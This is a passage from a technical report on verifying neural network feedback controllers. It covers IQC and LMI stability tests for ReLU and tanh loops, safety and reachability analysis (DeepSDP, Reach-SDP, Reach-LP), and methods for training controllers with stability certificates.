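The products also hold for one ReLU at different time steps, because the function is the same at each step. Vahedi Noori and colleagues turn them into hard IQCs that include all the Zames–Falb constraints with finite filters as special cases. They compare the new constraints with an earlier method of theirs, which combines several time steps of the plant into one longer step and uses static constraints on several copies of the activation. In both methods, the setting N determines how many time steps the constraints connect.

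For the benchmark with the gain α, they certified these largest values:

| Description of the activation | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, new IQCs | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |
| ReLU, older method | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| Slopes from 0 to 1, Zames–Falb IQCs | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Slopes from 0 to 1, older method | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |

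The differences at N = 1 are within the search tolerance. For larger N, the Zames–Falb result levels off at 0.911, while the result for ReLU increases by a factor of more than 100 between N = 2 and N = 3.

The real ReLU loop is stable for every positive α, which makes the jump less surprising. A positive output w affects later pre-activations through the impulse response of G, which begins with 2α, 1.92α and 0.96α and stays positive. Because the feedback is negative, each output can only lower later pre-activations. A ReLU outputs zero when its pre-activation is negative, so the oscillation that makes the linear loop unstable never starts, and only the decaying effect of the starting state remains.

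An analysis using only slope constraints could not have shown this, because the linear activation w = v satisfies all of them and makes the loop unstable at 1.087. But the example has only one neuron, and its impulse response suits ReLU very well, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to how much the analysis of a trained controller would improve. Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave extending their new IQCs to many ReLUs for future work.

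### The complete set of constraints for ReLU

Some quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLUs satisfies are not combinations of the pairwise products. Vahedi Noori and colleagues note that 2ⁿ copositivity conditions describe the complete set of quadratic constraints for n neurons. A symmetric matrix M is copositive if sᵀMs ≥ 0 for every vector s with no negative entries. This is a weaker condition than positive semidefiniteness. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere gives sᵀMs = 2s₁s₂, which is non-negative whenever s₁ and s₂ are, but is negative at s = (1, −1).

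The conditions come from considering each pattern of active and inactive neurons separately. Once the pattern is known, the layer is linear. Each active neuron has v = w = s and each inactive neuron has v = −s and w = 0, where s ≥ 0 is the size of its input. Substituting these values into a candidate constraint

(v, w)ᵀ Q (v, w) ≥ 0

gives sᵀMs ≥ 0, with a matrix M that depends on Q and the pattern. The constraint holds for all inputs exactly when M is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ patterns. With one neuron, there are only two conditions. If Q has diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, they are a ≥ 0 for the inactive case and a + 2b + c ≥ 0 for the active one.

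For two or more neurons that share an activation function, only two functions satisfy the complete set: the ReLU, max(0, v), and its flipped copy, min(0, v). The proof uses only the products from before:

1. Complementarity forces wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) = 0, so each output is either 0 or equal to its input.
2. The other products force all the nonzero entries of w and w − v to have the same sign.
3. If the sign is positive, every output is at least 0 and at least as large as its input, so it equals max(0, v). If the sign is negative, every output equals min(0, v).
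4. The function cannot follow one rule at an input a and the other at an input b. If it did, giving a to one neuron and b to another would produce entries with opposite signs.

The last step fails for a single neuron because there is no other neuron to compare it with, so its output may follow max(0, v) at some inputs and min(0, v) at others. Even the complete set for one neuron allows hardshrink, or any other function whose output is always either 0 or v. Comparing several neurons, or one neuron at several times, excludes these functions.

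No quadratic constraint can exclude the flipped copy of ReLU, min(0, v), because changing the signs of both v and w leaves every quadratic expression unchanged. This does not weaken a stability proof for a network without biases. Reversing the sign of every signal turns a trajectory of the ReLU loop into a trajectory of the loop with min(0, v), so the two loops are either both stable or both unstable.

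The complete set is too large to use directly for most controllers. A layer of 10 ReLUs has 1,024 patterns, and 64 ReLUs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Checking whether a single large matrix is copositive is also computationally hard. The standard relaxation requires M to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with no negative entries. This condition is an LMI. It is equivalent to copositivity for matrices up to 4 × 4, but it can exclude valid constraints for larger ones.

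The pairwise products avoid the patterns. For 64 neurons they have 8,256 multipliers, as many unknowns as the full-block sector multiplier, but they do not need its condition on every D. This makes them more practical for all but the smallest networks.

### Lyapunov functions with kinks

Even a complete description of the activation does not help if no quadratic Lyapunov function exists. Consider the loop

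x(k+1) = −0.3 x(k) − 1.7 max(0, x(k))

A positive state is multiplied by −2 and a negative state by −0.3. Starting at 1, the state goes to −2, 0.6, −1.2 and 0.36, so it shrinks by 40% every two steps. But x² rises from 1 to 4 in the first step, and with one state every quadratic Lyapunov function is a multiple of x². However, the function

V(x) = x² + 5 max(0, x)²

falls from 6 to 4, 2.16, 1.44 and 0.78 along the same trajectory. It decreases from every nonzero state, because each step multiplies it by 4/6 if x is positive and by 0.54 if x is negative.

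The Popov criterion searches for functions of this type by adding the integrals of the activations to a quadratic function. For a ReLU the integral is half the square of the output, so V becomes piecewise quadratic. Richardson and colleagues use

V(x) = xᵀPx + Φ(Hy)ᵀ Λ Φ(Hy)

where Φ applies the ReLU to each entry, y contains the pre-activations and Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive weights. The matrix H is unrestricted, so the kinks in V do not have to coincide with the states where the neurons switch on or off.

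Choosing H together with the other unknowns makes the matrix inequality nonlinear, so Richardson and colleagues propose two ways to turn it into an LMI. One keeps a full H and fixes Λ and another multiplier in advance. The other sets H to the identity, which returns the kinks to the points where the neurons switch but leaves no parameters for the engineer to choose.

Their Popov test also requires that no activation output affects a pre-activation at the same instant (N_vw = 0 in this report's notation). This limits the test to feedforward controllers with one hidden layer. Their circle test does not have this limit.

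*Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks* (Richardson, Turner and colleagues, 2024) extends both criteria to discrete time. In other work, Richardson, Gunn and Turner develop global criteria that also cover leaky ReLU and the absolute value function. They report that these criteria compare favourably with competing tests on several examples, including a Hopfield network (a type of recurrent network) with 100 states and 100 neurons.

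## Can the analysis show that the system stays within safe limits?

A stability proof shows where the state ends up. A safety proof shows that the state never enters a forbidden set, such as angles beyond a mechanical stop. Neither implies the other. The loop from earlier that maps (x, y) to (2y, 0) reaches zero within two steps from any starting state, but from (0, 1) it passes through (2, 0), which breaks a limit of |x| ≤ 1. The loop

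x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 3 tanh(x(k))

has the opposite problem. It maps the interval |x| ≤ 1.1 into itself, so a state that starts there stays there forever. But the controller overcorrects, and from any nonzero start in the interval the state ends up jumping between about 1.08 and −1.08.

There are two main ways to prove safety with the inequalities from the previous sections. One is to find a set inside the limits that no trajectory can leave. The other is to bound the states that the loop can reach after each step.

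### Keeping the ellipsoid inside the limits

The stability theorem already produces a set that no trajectory leaves, the ellipsoid x̃ᵀPx̃ ≤ 1. If it lies inside the allowed states, every trajectory that starts in it is safe for all time. Suppose the limits have the form |Hᵢx̃| ≤ hᵢ, where the row Hᵢ picks out one state or a combination of states. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, add one LMI for each limit:

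[ hᵢ², Hᵢ ; Hᵢᵀ, P ] ≥ 0

This is the containment LMI with Hᵢ in place of W₁ᵢ and hᵢ in place of dᵢ. It is equivalent to HᵢP⁻¹Hᵢᵀ ≤ hᵢ². In the pendulum example, the angle is limited to 2.5 rad and the speed to 6 rad/s, so the diagonal entries of P⁻¹ can be at most 6.25 and 36.

Interval bound propagation can start from the smallest box that contains the allowed states. The sectors then hold for every allowed state, and the safety LMIs also replace the original containment LMIs. But wide limits give loose sectors. With a limit of |x| ≤ 10, the loop x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.8 tanh(x(k)) has a lower sector slope of 0.1 and fails the test, which requires a slope above 0.25. The engineer can impose a tighter limit, such as |x| ≤ 3.9. The test then succeeds, and the result still proves safety for the original limit.

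The largest share of a box that an ellipsoid can fill shrinks as the number of states grows, from 79% with two states to 31% with four and 8% with six, however good the controller is. Obstacles are a bigger problem. An ellipsoid that contains both the starting state and the equilibrium also contains the straight line between them. If a forbidden region lies on that line, safety cannot be proved with an ellipsoid, even if the controller steers around the region.

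### Limits on the input

A similar LMI can show that the controller never asks for more than the actuator can deliver. For an input ũ with the limit ū, require multipliers μᵢ ≥ 0 such that

ũ² − ū² x̃ᵀPx̃ + Σᵢ μᵢ sᵢ(ξ) ≤ 0 for every ξ

where ũ = N_ux x̃ + N_uw w̃ and sᵢ is the sector product of neuron i. Inside the ellipsoid x̃ᵀPx̃ is at most 1 and the sector products are non-negative, so |ũ| ≤ ū. The condition is linear in P and the μᵢ, so it can join the others in the same semidefinite program.

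The LMI bound on the input can be very loose for tanh networks. In the one-neuron loop with the certified interval |x| ≤ 3.32, the sector allows w to be as large as x, so this LMI cannot prove a limit below 0.8 × 3.32 = 2.66. The real input never exceeds 0.8. Interval bound propagation finds the correct limit immediately because it accounts for tanh levelling off.

Another option is to build the limit into the controller. Yin and colleagues suggest applying tanh to the network's output in their imitation-learning work, which keeps each input within fixed bounds. For a ReLU network, two extra layers can clip the output exactly:

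p = u̲ + max(0, u_raw − u̲), u = ū − max(0, ū − p)

With limits of ±1, a raw output of 3 gives p = 3 and u = 1, and a raw output of −2 gives p = −1 and u = −1. The extra units go into the activation block with the others, and the analysis must then show that the loop behaves well with the clipped input.

### Enclosing a network's outputs

The second approach to safety needs a bound on the network's output over a given set of inputs. Fazlyab and colleagues compute this bound with a semidefinite program called DeepSDP. It separates weights from activations as the stability test does, but adds the constant 1 to the vector (x, w). The inequalities can then contain linear and constant terms, so the method needs no equilibrium or shift of coordinates.

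Three expressions go into the program:

- **The input set.** For a box, each input satisfies (xᵢ − x̲ᵢ)(x̄ᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0.
- **The network.** The activations satisfy sector, slope or ReLU constraints of the kind described earlier, with v computed from x, w and the biases.
- **The output.** The property to prove is cᵀf(x) ≤ d, where f is the network and c is a chosen direction.

The solver looks for multipliers that make

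(input-set terms) + (network terms) + 2(cᵀf(x) − d) ≤ 0

for every x and w. The first two groups are non-negative for the real network, so the last term cannot be positive. Since d appears linearly, the program can also minimize it to find the best provable bound.

Take a single neuron with output w, input x between −1 and 1, and the sector [0, 1]. To prove that w is at most 1, give the input constraint the multiplier 1 and the sector constraint the multiplier 2. Then

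(1 − x²) + 2w(x − w) + 2(w − 1) = −(1 − w)² − (x − w)²

and the right side is never positive. The bound is exact for ReLU. It also holds for tanh, whose largest output on this interval is 0.76.

Each direction c gives a half-space that contains all the outputs, and several directions together give a polytope. The program can also search for the smallest enclosing ellipsoid. The analysis uses the actual pre-activations instead of shifted ones, so constraints that couple different neurons remain valid even if the network has biases. In the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, coupling neurons within a layer made no visible difference, but coupling neurons in different layers tightened the bounds considerably.

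They also compared upper bounds on the output of random ReLU networks with ten inputs, each within 0.2 of 1. The values are averages over 100 networks for each depth:

| Hidden layers | True maximum | DeepSDP | Linear program | DeepSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 368.65 | 79 s |
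| 5 | – | 218.8 | 3,004.9 | 165 s |

Mixed-integer programming finds the true maximum, but it took 26 seconds for two layers and becomes much slower as the network grows. DeepSDP's bound is 5% too high with one layer and 24% too high with two. The linear program takes almost no time, but its bounds loosen much faster as layers are added.

### A box that maps into itself

Fazlyab and colleagues then used the enclosure to prove safety for a closed loop. If every state that can follow a state in a box is also in that box, no trajectory that starts in the box ever leaves it. This proves safety for all time without a Lyapunov function, but it doesn't prove convergence.

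Their plant has two states:

x₁(k+1) = 1.2 x₁(k) + 1.2 x₂(k) + u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 1.2 x₂(k) + 0.5 u(k)

A ReLU network with layers of 32 and 16 units was trained to imitate a model predictive controller. The states must stay within ±5 and the input within ±1. The largest box that the analysis could certify was |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 0.65, which is less than 2% of the allowed area.

Almost all of the shortfall comes from the input limit and the choice of a square, rather than from the semidefinite program. At the corner of a square where both states equal r, the next x₁ is 2.4r + u. Keeping it at or below r requires u ≤ −1.4r, which the input limit allows only if r is at most 0.71. No controller could keep the state in a larger square, so the certified one is within 10% of the best possible. A set of a different shape might cover much more of the allowed area.

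### Reach-SDP

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) handles starting sets far from the equilibrium by enclosing the states that the loop can reach at each step. The goal is to solve a reach-avoid problem, which means showing that every trajectory from a starting set is in a goal set after N steps and has not entered a forbidden set before then. Computing the exact reachable sets is generally intractable, so the method uses larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets meet both requirements, the exact ones do too.

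Bounding the network's output separately and then adding it to the plant's own motion can give bounds that are far too loose. In the one-neuron loop with u = −0.8 tanh(x), states with |x| ≤ 1 shrink to |x| ≤ 0.59, 0.28 and 0.12 in three steps. An analysis that bounds 1.2x and u separately has to allow for a controller that pushes the state outwards, so its bounds grow to 1.81, 2.93 and 4.31, and a loop that converges quickly appears to diverge.

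Reach-SDP keeps the two connected by putting the plant into the output term of the semidefinite program. For one step from a known set, the parts are:

- **Input-set constraint.** For a polytope Hx ≤ h, the differences Hᵢx − hᵢ are all negative or zero, so the product of any two is non-negative. The program adds these products with non-negative weights. An ellipsoid |Ex + e| ≤ 1 needs only one term, μ(1 − |Ex + e|²) with μ ≥ 0.
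- **Network constraint.** Each ReLU satisfies w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, and each pair of ReLUs satisfies the coupled slope constraint. The two clipping layers are part of the network.
- **Output-set condition.** The next state must satisfy cᵀ(Ax + Bu) ≤ d for each face of the new polytope, or lie inside a new ellipsoid.

For a polytope, the semidefinite program is then

minimize d such that (input-set terms) + (network terms) + 2(cᵀ(Ax + Bu) − d) ≤ 0 for every x and w

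with one program per face. The engineer has to choose the directions c beforehand, which is difficult with many states. For an ellipsoid, a single program minimizes the volume, and a Schur complement makes the condition convex. The enclosure from one step becomes the input set for the next.

In the one-neuron loop, this calculation gives the exact interval at every step if it uses the local sector [tanh(r)/r, 1] for states with |x| ≤ r. The solver can use the fact that the same x drives both the plant and the controller.

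### The quadrotor experiment

Hu and colleagues applied the method to a simulated quadrotor whose six states are three positions and three velocities. They treated the tangents of the pitch and roll angles as inputs, which makes the model linear. They trained the controller, which has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, on 4,531 samples from a nonlinear model predictive controller. With the clipping layers included, the matrix in each semidefinite program is 77 × 77, and there are 2,415 possible pairs of neurons to couple.

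The starting set is an ellipsoid that extends 0.05 m in each position and 0.01 m/s in each velocity. At its centre, the quadrotor is at x = 4.7 m and y = 4.7 m, moving at 0.95 m/s towards a limit at x = 5 m. The quadrotor must be inside a box of positions after ten steps, which take one second. Ten ellipsoids, one enclosing the possible states at each step, prove that it reaches the box without crossing the limit.

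The paper uses only plots to show how tightly the ellipsoids enclose the exact reachable sets, and it gives no run time. It lists a speed limit of 1 m/s in each direction, which cannot be part of the verified result. The quadrotor starts almost at rest in the y direction, at 4.65 m or more, and must reach 3.5 m or less in one second. It would have to travel at least 1.15 m in that time, which would exceed the limit.

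### How the excess accumulates

Even an analysis that treats the plant and network together loses accuracy over time, because each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, which is slightly too large. A larger starting set loosens the bounds on the activations, which makes the next enclosure even larger.

The shape of the enclosure can make the bounds loose even in a purely linear loop. Suppose each step turns a two-dimensional state by 45° and shrinks it by 20%. The states start in the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1, and the analysis encloses them in an upright square after each step. A square turned by 45° needs an upright square 1.41 times as wide to contain it, so the enclosure grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 per step. After ten steps it extends to ±3.4 in each coordinate, although the actual states are all within 0.11 of zero in each coordinate.

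If we bound two steps together, the total turn is 90°, so the turned square is upright again and the enclosure is exact. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the same remedy for what it calls "excess conservatism" in repeated one-step bounds. For nonlinear plants, *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses quick one-step bounds by default and refines them with tighter bounds over several steps. The one-step sets provide the ranges of the plant's nonlinear functions used in the multi-step bounds.

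Bounding several steps together requires a copy of the network for each step. For the quadrotor, a ten-step problem would contain 700 neurons instead of 70. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this trade-off between computation and tightness, and uses one-step bounds, which take less computation.

### Faster and tighter methods since 2020

The first improvement was in speed. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) replaces the quadratic constraints with linear ones. Its method, Reach-LP, bounds the controller's output above and below with linear functions of the state, then uses linear programs to bound the next state. The bounds on the control input still depend on the state, so the analysis preserves the connection between the controller and the plant.

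*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) compares the methods on a double integrator, a plant whose two states are position and velocity and whose input is acceleration. The error is the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1:

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and plant bounded separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
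| Reach-SDP | 42.6 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, starting set cut into 16 | 670 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, starting set cut into 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |

Reach-LP is about 2,500 times as fast as Reach-SDP, but its bounds are much looser. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces makes Reach-LP's bounds tighter than those Reach-SDP gives without splitting, and Reach-LP is still 160 times as fast. When both methods use the same number of pieces, the quadratic constraints in Reach-SDP give tighter bounds. Splitting takes little computation here because the system has only two states, and the number of pieces grows quickly as states are added.

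The bounds can be useful despite these errors. With an error of 206, Everett and colleagues could still use Reach-SDP to prove that the state reaches a square of side 0.5 around the origin, presumably because the simulated states had shrunk to a tiny region by then.

Depth affects run time more. For networks with ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took under 0.75 seconds. Everett and colleagues also bounded the reachable states of the six-state quadrotor over 12 steps in 4.89 seconds, accounting for bounded sensor noise and disturbances, which Reach-SDP does not cover.

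More recent work on quadratic constraints aims to make each one tighter. For a tanh neuron with inputs between 1 and 3, the sector is bounded by lines through the origin with slopes 0.33 and 0.76. At an input of 3 it allows outputs up to 2.28, although tanh never exceeds 1. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead fit quadratic inequalities to the relevant part of the curve. They generate each candidate inequality from sample points on and off the graph, then verify it over the whole range because it could fail between the samples. To verify it, they replace tanh with a polynomial plus an error bound and try to prove the inequality using sums of squares, which are never negative.

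Each verified inequality enters the same semidefinite program as before, with its own multiplier. For ReLU, where the constraints on a single neuron are already exact, Khalife and colleagues instead couple neurons in blocks and tighten their input and output ranges. They report smaller enclosures for both kinds of network.

### What a finite horizon leaves open

A reachability proof for N steps covers only those N steps. In this report's first example, x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − tanh(x(k)), a 20-step proof that a state starting at 5 stays below 5.1 would be correct, even though the state later grows without limit. The quadrotor is also still moving when its proof ends, since with its tilt limited to 20° it cannot travel 1.15 m from rest and stop again within one second.

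One way to close this gap is to combine the two approaches. Reachability analysis covers the first N steps, including any obstacles. If the enclosure at step N lies inside a certified ellipsoid that is within the limits, the Lyapunov function guarantees that the trajectory stays safe at all later steps and converges. Alternatively, if the enclosure at some step fits inside an earlier one and the loop does not change with time, the state can never leave the union of the enclosures from the earlier step to the later one. The box that maps into itself is the simplest case.

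Both approaches check the limits only at the sampling instants. A quadrotor flying at 1 m/s with a time step of 0.1 seconds moves 10 cm between checks, so the engineer has to add a margin or bound the motion in between.

Forward reachability also starts from a set the engineer has chosen, and does not find all the safe starting states. Working backwards from the goal would find them, but this is harder because a ReLU that outputs zero could have had any negative input, so the sets of possible earlier states quickly become unbounded. The 2021 extension of Reach-LP avoids inverting the network. It first bounds the states from which some permitted input would reach the goal, then keeps only those from which every input within the linear bounds on the controller would reach it. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable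 algorithm yet solves the backward problem directly. Its method computes a set that is too large, then searches inside it for the largest part whose forward enclosure stays within the goal.

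## Can a controller be trained so that it passes the test?

Ordinary training does not favor networks that the stability test can certify. The controllers −0.8 tanh(x) and −4 tanh(x) + 3.2 tanh(x) receive the same reward, yet the sector test certifies a far larger interval for the single-neuron controller. An engineer who trains first and tests later may have to reject a good controller, and the failed test gives little guidance on how to change the weights. Several groups have therefore built the test into training. This is difficult mainly because the test is an LMI only when the weights are fixed.

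### Why it is hard to find the weights and the proof together

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), the controller u = −cw with w = tanh(hx), and the Lyapunov function V(x) = px². After one step, V equals p(1.2x − cw)², which contains the product pc². This expression is linear in p when c is fixed, but not when the solver must choose both p and c. The sector term is also nonlinear when the solver must choose both λ and h, because it contains their product.

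No other formula in the same weights can remove the difficulty, because the stabilizing weights do not form a convex set. For example, −4 tanh(0.25x) and −0.25 tanh(4x) both have slope −1 at zero, so both multiply a small state by 0.2 per step. Averaging their weights gives −2.125 tanh(2.125x), which has slope −4.5 at zero and multiplies a small state by −3.3 per step, so the loop is unstable.

In the design of linear controllers, engineers get around this by changing the unknowns. With u = kx, stability requires (1.2 + k)²p < p. Let q = 1/p and l = kq. The condition is then equivalent to

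[ q, 1.2q + l ; 1.2q + l, q ] > 0

which is linear in q and l. The solver finds these two numbers, and the engineer recovers the gain as k = l/q. With several states, Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ play the same roles.

### Loop transformation

Yin and colleagues extend this change of unknowns to networks in their work on imitation learning. The original sector inequality is an obstacle because it contains the term −αβv², where v depends on the weights, and this term has the wrong sign for a Schur complement. Setting α to zero removes the term, but an unstable plant then needs a stabilizing linear bypass, as with any sector that contains zero.

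They instead split each activation into its midpoint slope and a remainder, as in the earlier example with tanh(x) = 0.602x + r(x). Scaling the remainder gives

w = ½(α + β) v + ½(β − α) z, with v² − z² ≥ 0

Let N′ be the interconnection matrix after this change, so that (u, v) = N′(x, z). The main condition becomes

x(k+1)ᵀP x(k+1) + vᵀΛv < xᵀPx + zᵀΛz for every (x, z) ≠ 0

Both x(k+1) and v are linear in x and z, so the condition has the form of the Lyapunov condition for a linear system that maps (x, z) to (x(k+1), v), with Lyapunov matrix diag(P, Λ). The same change of variables as before, now with Q = diag(Q₁, Q₂), Q₁ = P⁻¹, Q₂ = Λ⁻¹ and L = N′Q, turns the condition into a single LMI in Q and L.

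The safety limits from the previous section also remain linear in Q₁, since they become HᵢQ₁Hᵢᵀ ≤ hᵢ². Maximizing the volume of the certified ellipsoid, which was not a convex problem in P, becomes convex when written as maximizing log det Q₁ over Q₁.

This LMI alone does not produce a feedforward network, however. It treats every entry of N′ as free, so a solution usually lacks the layered pattern of zeros. The slopes α and β also depend on the weights, through interval bound propagation. Yin and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary weights N as separate unknowns and add the equation

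f(N) Q = L

where f recomputes the sectors and carries out the loop transformation. This equation is not convex, so all the difficulty of the joint problem is now in one place.

### Imitation learning with a certificate

The training objective is a weighted sum of two terms: the error in imitating an expert controller, with weight η₁, and −log det Q₁, with weight η₂. Yin and colleagues minimize it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three steps:

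1. Adjust the weights N by gradient descent to reduce the imitation error and the mismatch between f(N)Q and L.
2. Keep N fixed and solve a semidefinite program for the Q and L that satisfy the LMIs, match N closely and give a large ellipsoid.
3. Add the remaining mismatch to a running total, which makes the same mismatch more expensive in the next round.

Because of the non-convex equation, ADMM may miss the best solution or fail to converge. The semidefinite program is also much larger than in the analysis of a finished network. For a controller with two inputs, one output and 64 neurons, it has about 4,360 unknowns instead of 67. The networks in their three examples are smaller, with two hidden layers of tanh units each:

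| Plant | States | Expert | Units per layer | Final mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | model predictive controller | 10 | 0.17 |
| Scale-model aircraft, pitch motion | 2 | linear-quadratic regulator | 16 | not given |
| Car steering | 4 | model predictive controller | 10 | 0.14 and 0.08 |

The aircraft and car examples each compare two networks trained with different values of η₂. As expected, the larger η₂ gave a larger certified region and a less accurate imitation. For the car, raising η₂ from 100 to 500 increased det Q₁ from 543 to 663, which makes the region's volume about 10% larger. The loss of accuracy is shown only in plots. Neither example includes a network trained without the certificate, so the examples do not show how much the certificate itself reduces accuracy.

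Both aircraft networks have a larger certified region than the linear expert they imitate, a linear-quadratic regulator. This regulator is the linear controller that minimizes a quadratic cost, and on this linear plant it brings every starting state to zero. Its certified region is an ellipsoid of starting states from which the aircraft provably stays within its limits. The improvement is therefore in safety, and it is possible because the regulator was not designed for those limits.

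The mismatch in the last column matters because the proof applies to the matrix LQ⁻¹, but the engineer deploys the weights N. For the linearized pendulum, the controller's gain from angle to torque must exceed 0.74 Nm/rad to counter gravity. If the whole mismatch of 0.17 were in that one entry of N′, it would be 23% of the required gain. Running the original stability test on the final weights would show whether the guarantee covers them, and the test is an LMI again once the weights are fixed. Yin and colleagues do not report running it.

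The pendulum model is another weak point. It replaces sin θ with θ but allows angles up to 2.5 rad, where this approximation overstates the gravity term by a factor of four. The certificate applies to the linear equations and gives little assurance about a real pendulum at such angles.

A neural network can run faster than the model predictive controller it imitates, which is a practical reason to train one. Simulating 500 steps of the car took 0.38 seconds with the model predictive controller and 0.012 seconds or less with either network.

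None of these networks has biases. Yin and colleagues wanted the network to output zero at the equilibrium, and biases would have made this another non-convex condition. They concede that leaving biases out underuses the network. In 2026 Biazetto and colleagues applied stability-certified imitation learning to reaction–diffusion equations, which describe a quantity that spreads along a line while it grows or decays. They avoid the restriction on biases by correcting only the output bias, as described earlier.

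### Projection after each learning step

Without an expert, the controller has to learn from reward. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) alternate between a policy gradient step, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a projection step, which uses a semidefinite program to find certified weights as close as possible to the new ones.

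For example, with the controller u = kx, the plant that grows by 20% per step is stabilized when k lies between −2.2 and −0.2. If the reward is higher for smaller inputs, a learning step might move k from −0.3 to −0.1, and the projection would return it to the edge of the stable range at −0.2.

Their controllers receive only some of the plant's states, so they are recurrent networks with an internal state. The change of unknowns from the previous method no longer works with partial measurements. With u = KCx, the product L = KCQ is still a convenient unknown, but there may be no K that produces a given solution L, because the measurement matrix C is fixed.

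Gu and colleagues therefore keep the transformed weights as unknowns. Their matrix inequality then contains both Q and Q⁻¹, which makes it non-convex. They replace the inverse with a tangent. For a single number q and any guess p̄ of its inverse,

1/q ≥ 2p̄ − p̄²q

because the difference is (1 − p̄q)²/q. The right side is linear in q, and using it makes the condition stricter, so every solution is still valid. With p̄ = 1, the two sides agree at q = 1. At q = 1.5 they are 0.67 and 0.5, and at q = 2 they are 0.5 and 0. The condition is thus exact at the guess and becomes very demanding far from it. Each projection provides the guess for the next one. The last certified controller always satisfies the updated condition, so the projection can never run out of solutions.

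The experiments compared the method with plain policy gradient on six simulated tasks: a linear pendulum, a nonlinear pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-link pendulum with one motor, car steering, and frequency control in a power grid with ten generators. The controllers had 16 tanh units and 16 internal states, or 20 of each for the grid. With projection, all the trajectories shown converge. With plain policy gradient, some trajectories diverged in every task except steering, where the plant is stable without control. The certified controllers also got higher rewards on most tasks, according to plots of three runs each.

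The constraint appears to improve performance here, but the projection uses a model of the plant, which plain policy gradient does not. On the cart, the car and the grid, the method reached its best reward after a single step, which suggests that the semidefinite program produced most of the improvement and learning added little. A fairer comparison would have started policy gradient from the same stabilizing controller.

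The analysis of the nonlinear pendulum bounds θ − sin θ by a sector used for angles up to 1.4 rad. The theorem has no containment condition to keep the angle in this range, so the guarantee covers only starting states in a level set of the Lyapunov function where the angle stays within the range. For the linear plants, the guarantee covers every starting state.

### Dissipativity

A stable loop can still respond badly to wind or sensor noise. Junnarkar and colleagues cover such disturbances with dissipativity, which generalizes the Lyapunov condition. Let d be the disturbance and e the signal that should stay small. The loop is dissipative with respect to a supply rate s(d, e) if some non-negative storage function S satisfies

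S(x(T)) − S(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ s(d, e) dt

for every T and every trajectory. If S is stored energy, the condition means that the loop cannot gain more energy than its surroundings supply.

The supply rate s determines what is guaranteed. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², a loop that starts at rest cannot amplify the total energy of the disturbance by more than γ², so γ bounds its gain. For example, if dx/dt = −x + d, e = x and S = x², then S changes at the rate −2x² + 2xd, which is at most d² − x², so the gain is at most 1. With s = 0 and a positive definite storage function, the condition proves that the equilibrium is stable. Because Junnarkar and colleagues use a non-strict inequality, the condition then proves that S never increases but not that the state converges.

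Their controller is a recurrent implicit network, which has an internal state and hidden units that may feed back on one another. Unlike Gu and colleagues, they find an exact change of unknowns for partial measurements, based on one that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali introduced for linear controllers in 1997. The new unknowns are blocks of P and P⁻¹ together with products of the weights, P and Λ. For a given description of the plant's uncertainty, the resulting LMI has a solution if and only if some controller with as many states as the plant passes the test with positive definite P and Λ.

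This method also works for feedforward connections between the hidden units. One of the new unknowns is ΛW, where W contains the weights between hidden units. Since Λ is diagonal, an entry of ΛW is zero exactly when the same entry of W is. The layered pattern of zeros can therefore be imposed directly on ΛW, which keeps the problem convex.

Each round of training has up to four stages:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights.
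2. An LMI test looks for a P and Λ that certify the new weights. If it finds them, the next round begins.
3. Otherwise, a semidefinite program projects the controller in the new unknowns, which yields a P and Λ that certify at least one controller.
4. With this P and Λ fixed, another semidefinite program finds the certified weights closest to the ones that learning proposed.

The last stage is included because points that are close together in the new unknowns can be far apart in the weights. Without this stage, training varied more between runs and the reward was more likely to drop suddenly.

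The exact change of unknowns works because Junnarkar and colleagues use the global sector [0, 1], whose lower slope of zero removes the term −αβv². This sector also limits which controllers can be certified, because the linear part of each one must pass the test by itself, with the activations only correcting it. The certified set includes every certified linear controller of the same order, since a network can give its activations zero weight. The best certified network is therefore at least as good as the best certified linear controller, provided that training finds it.

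### Disk margins

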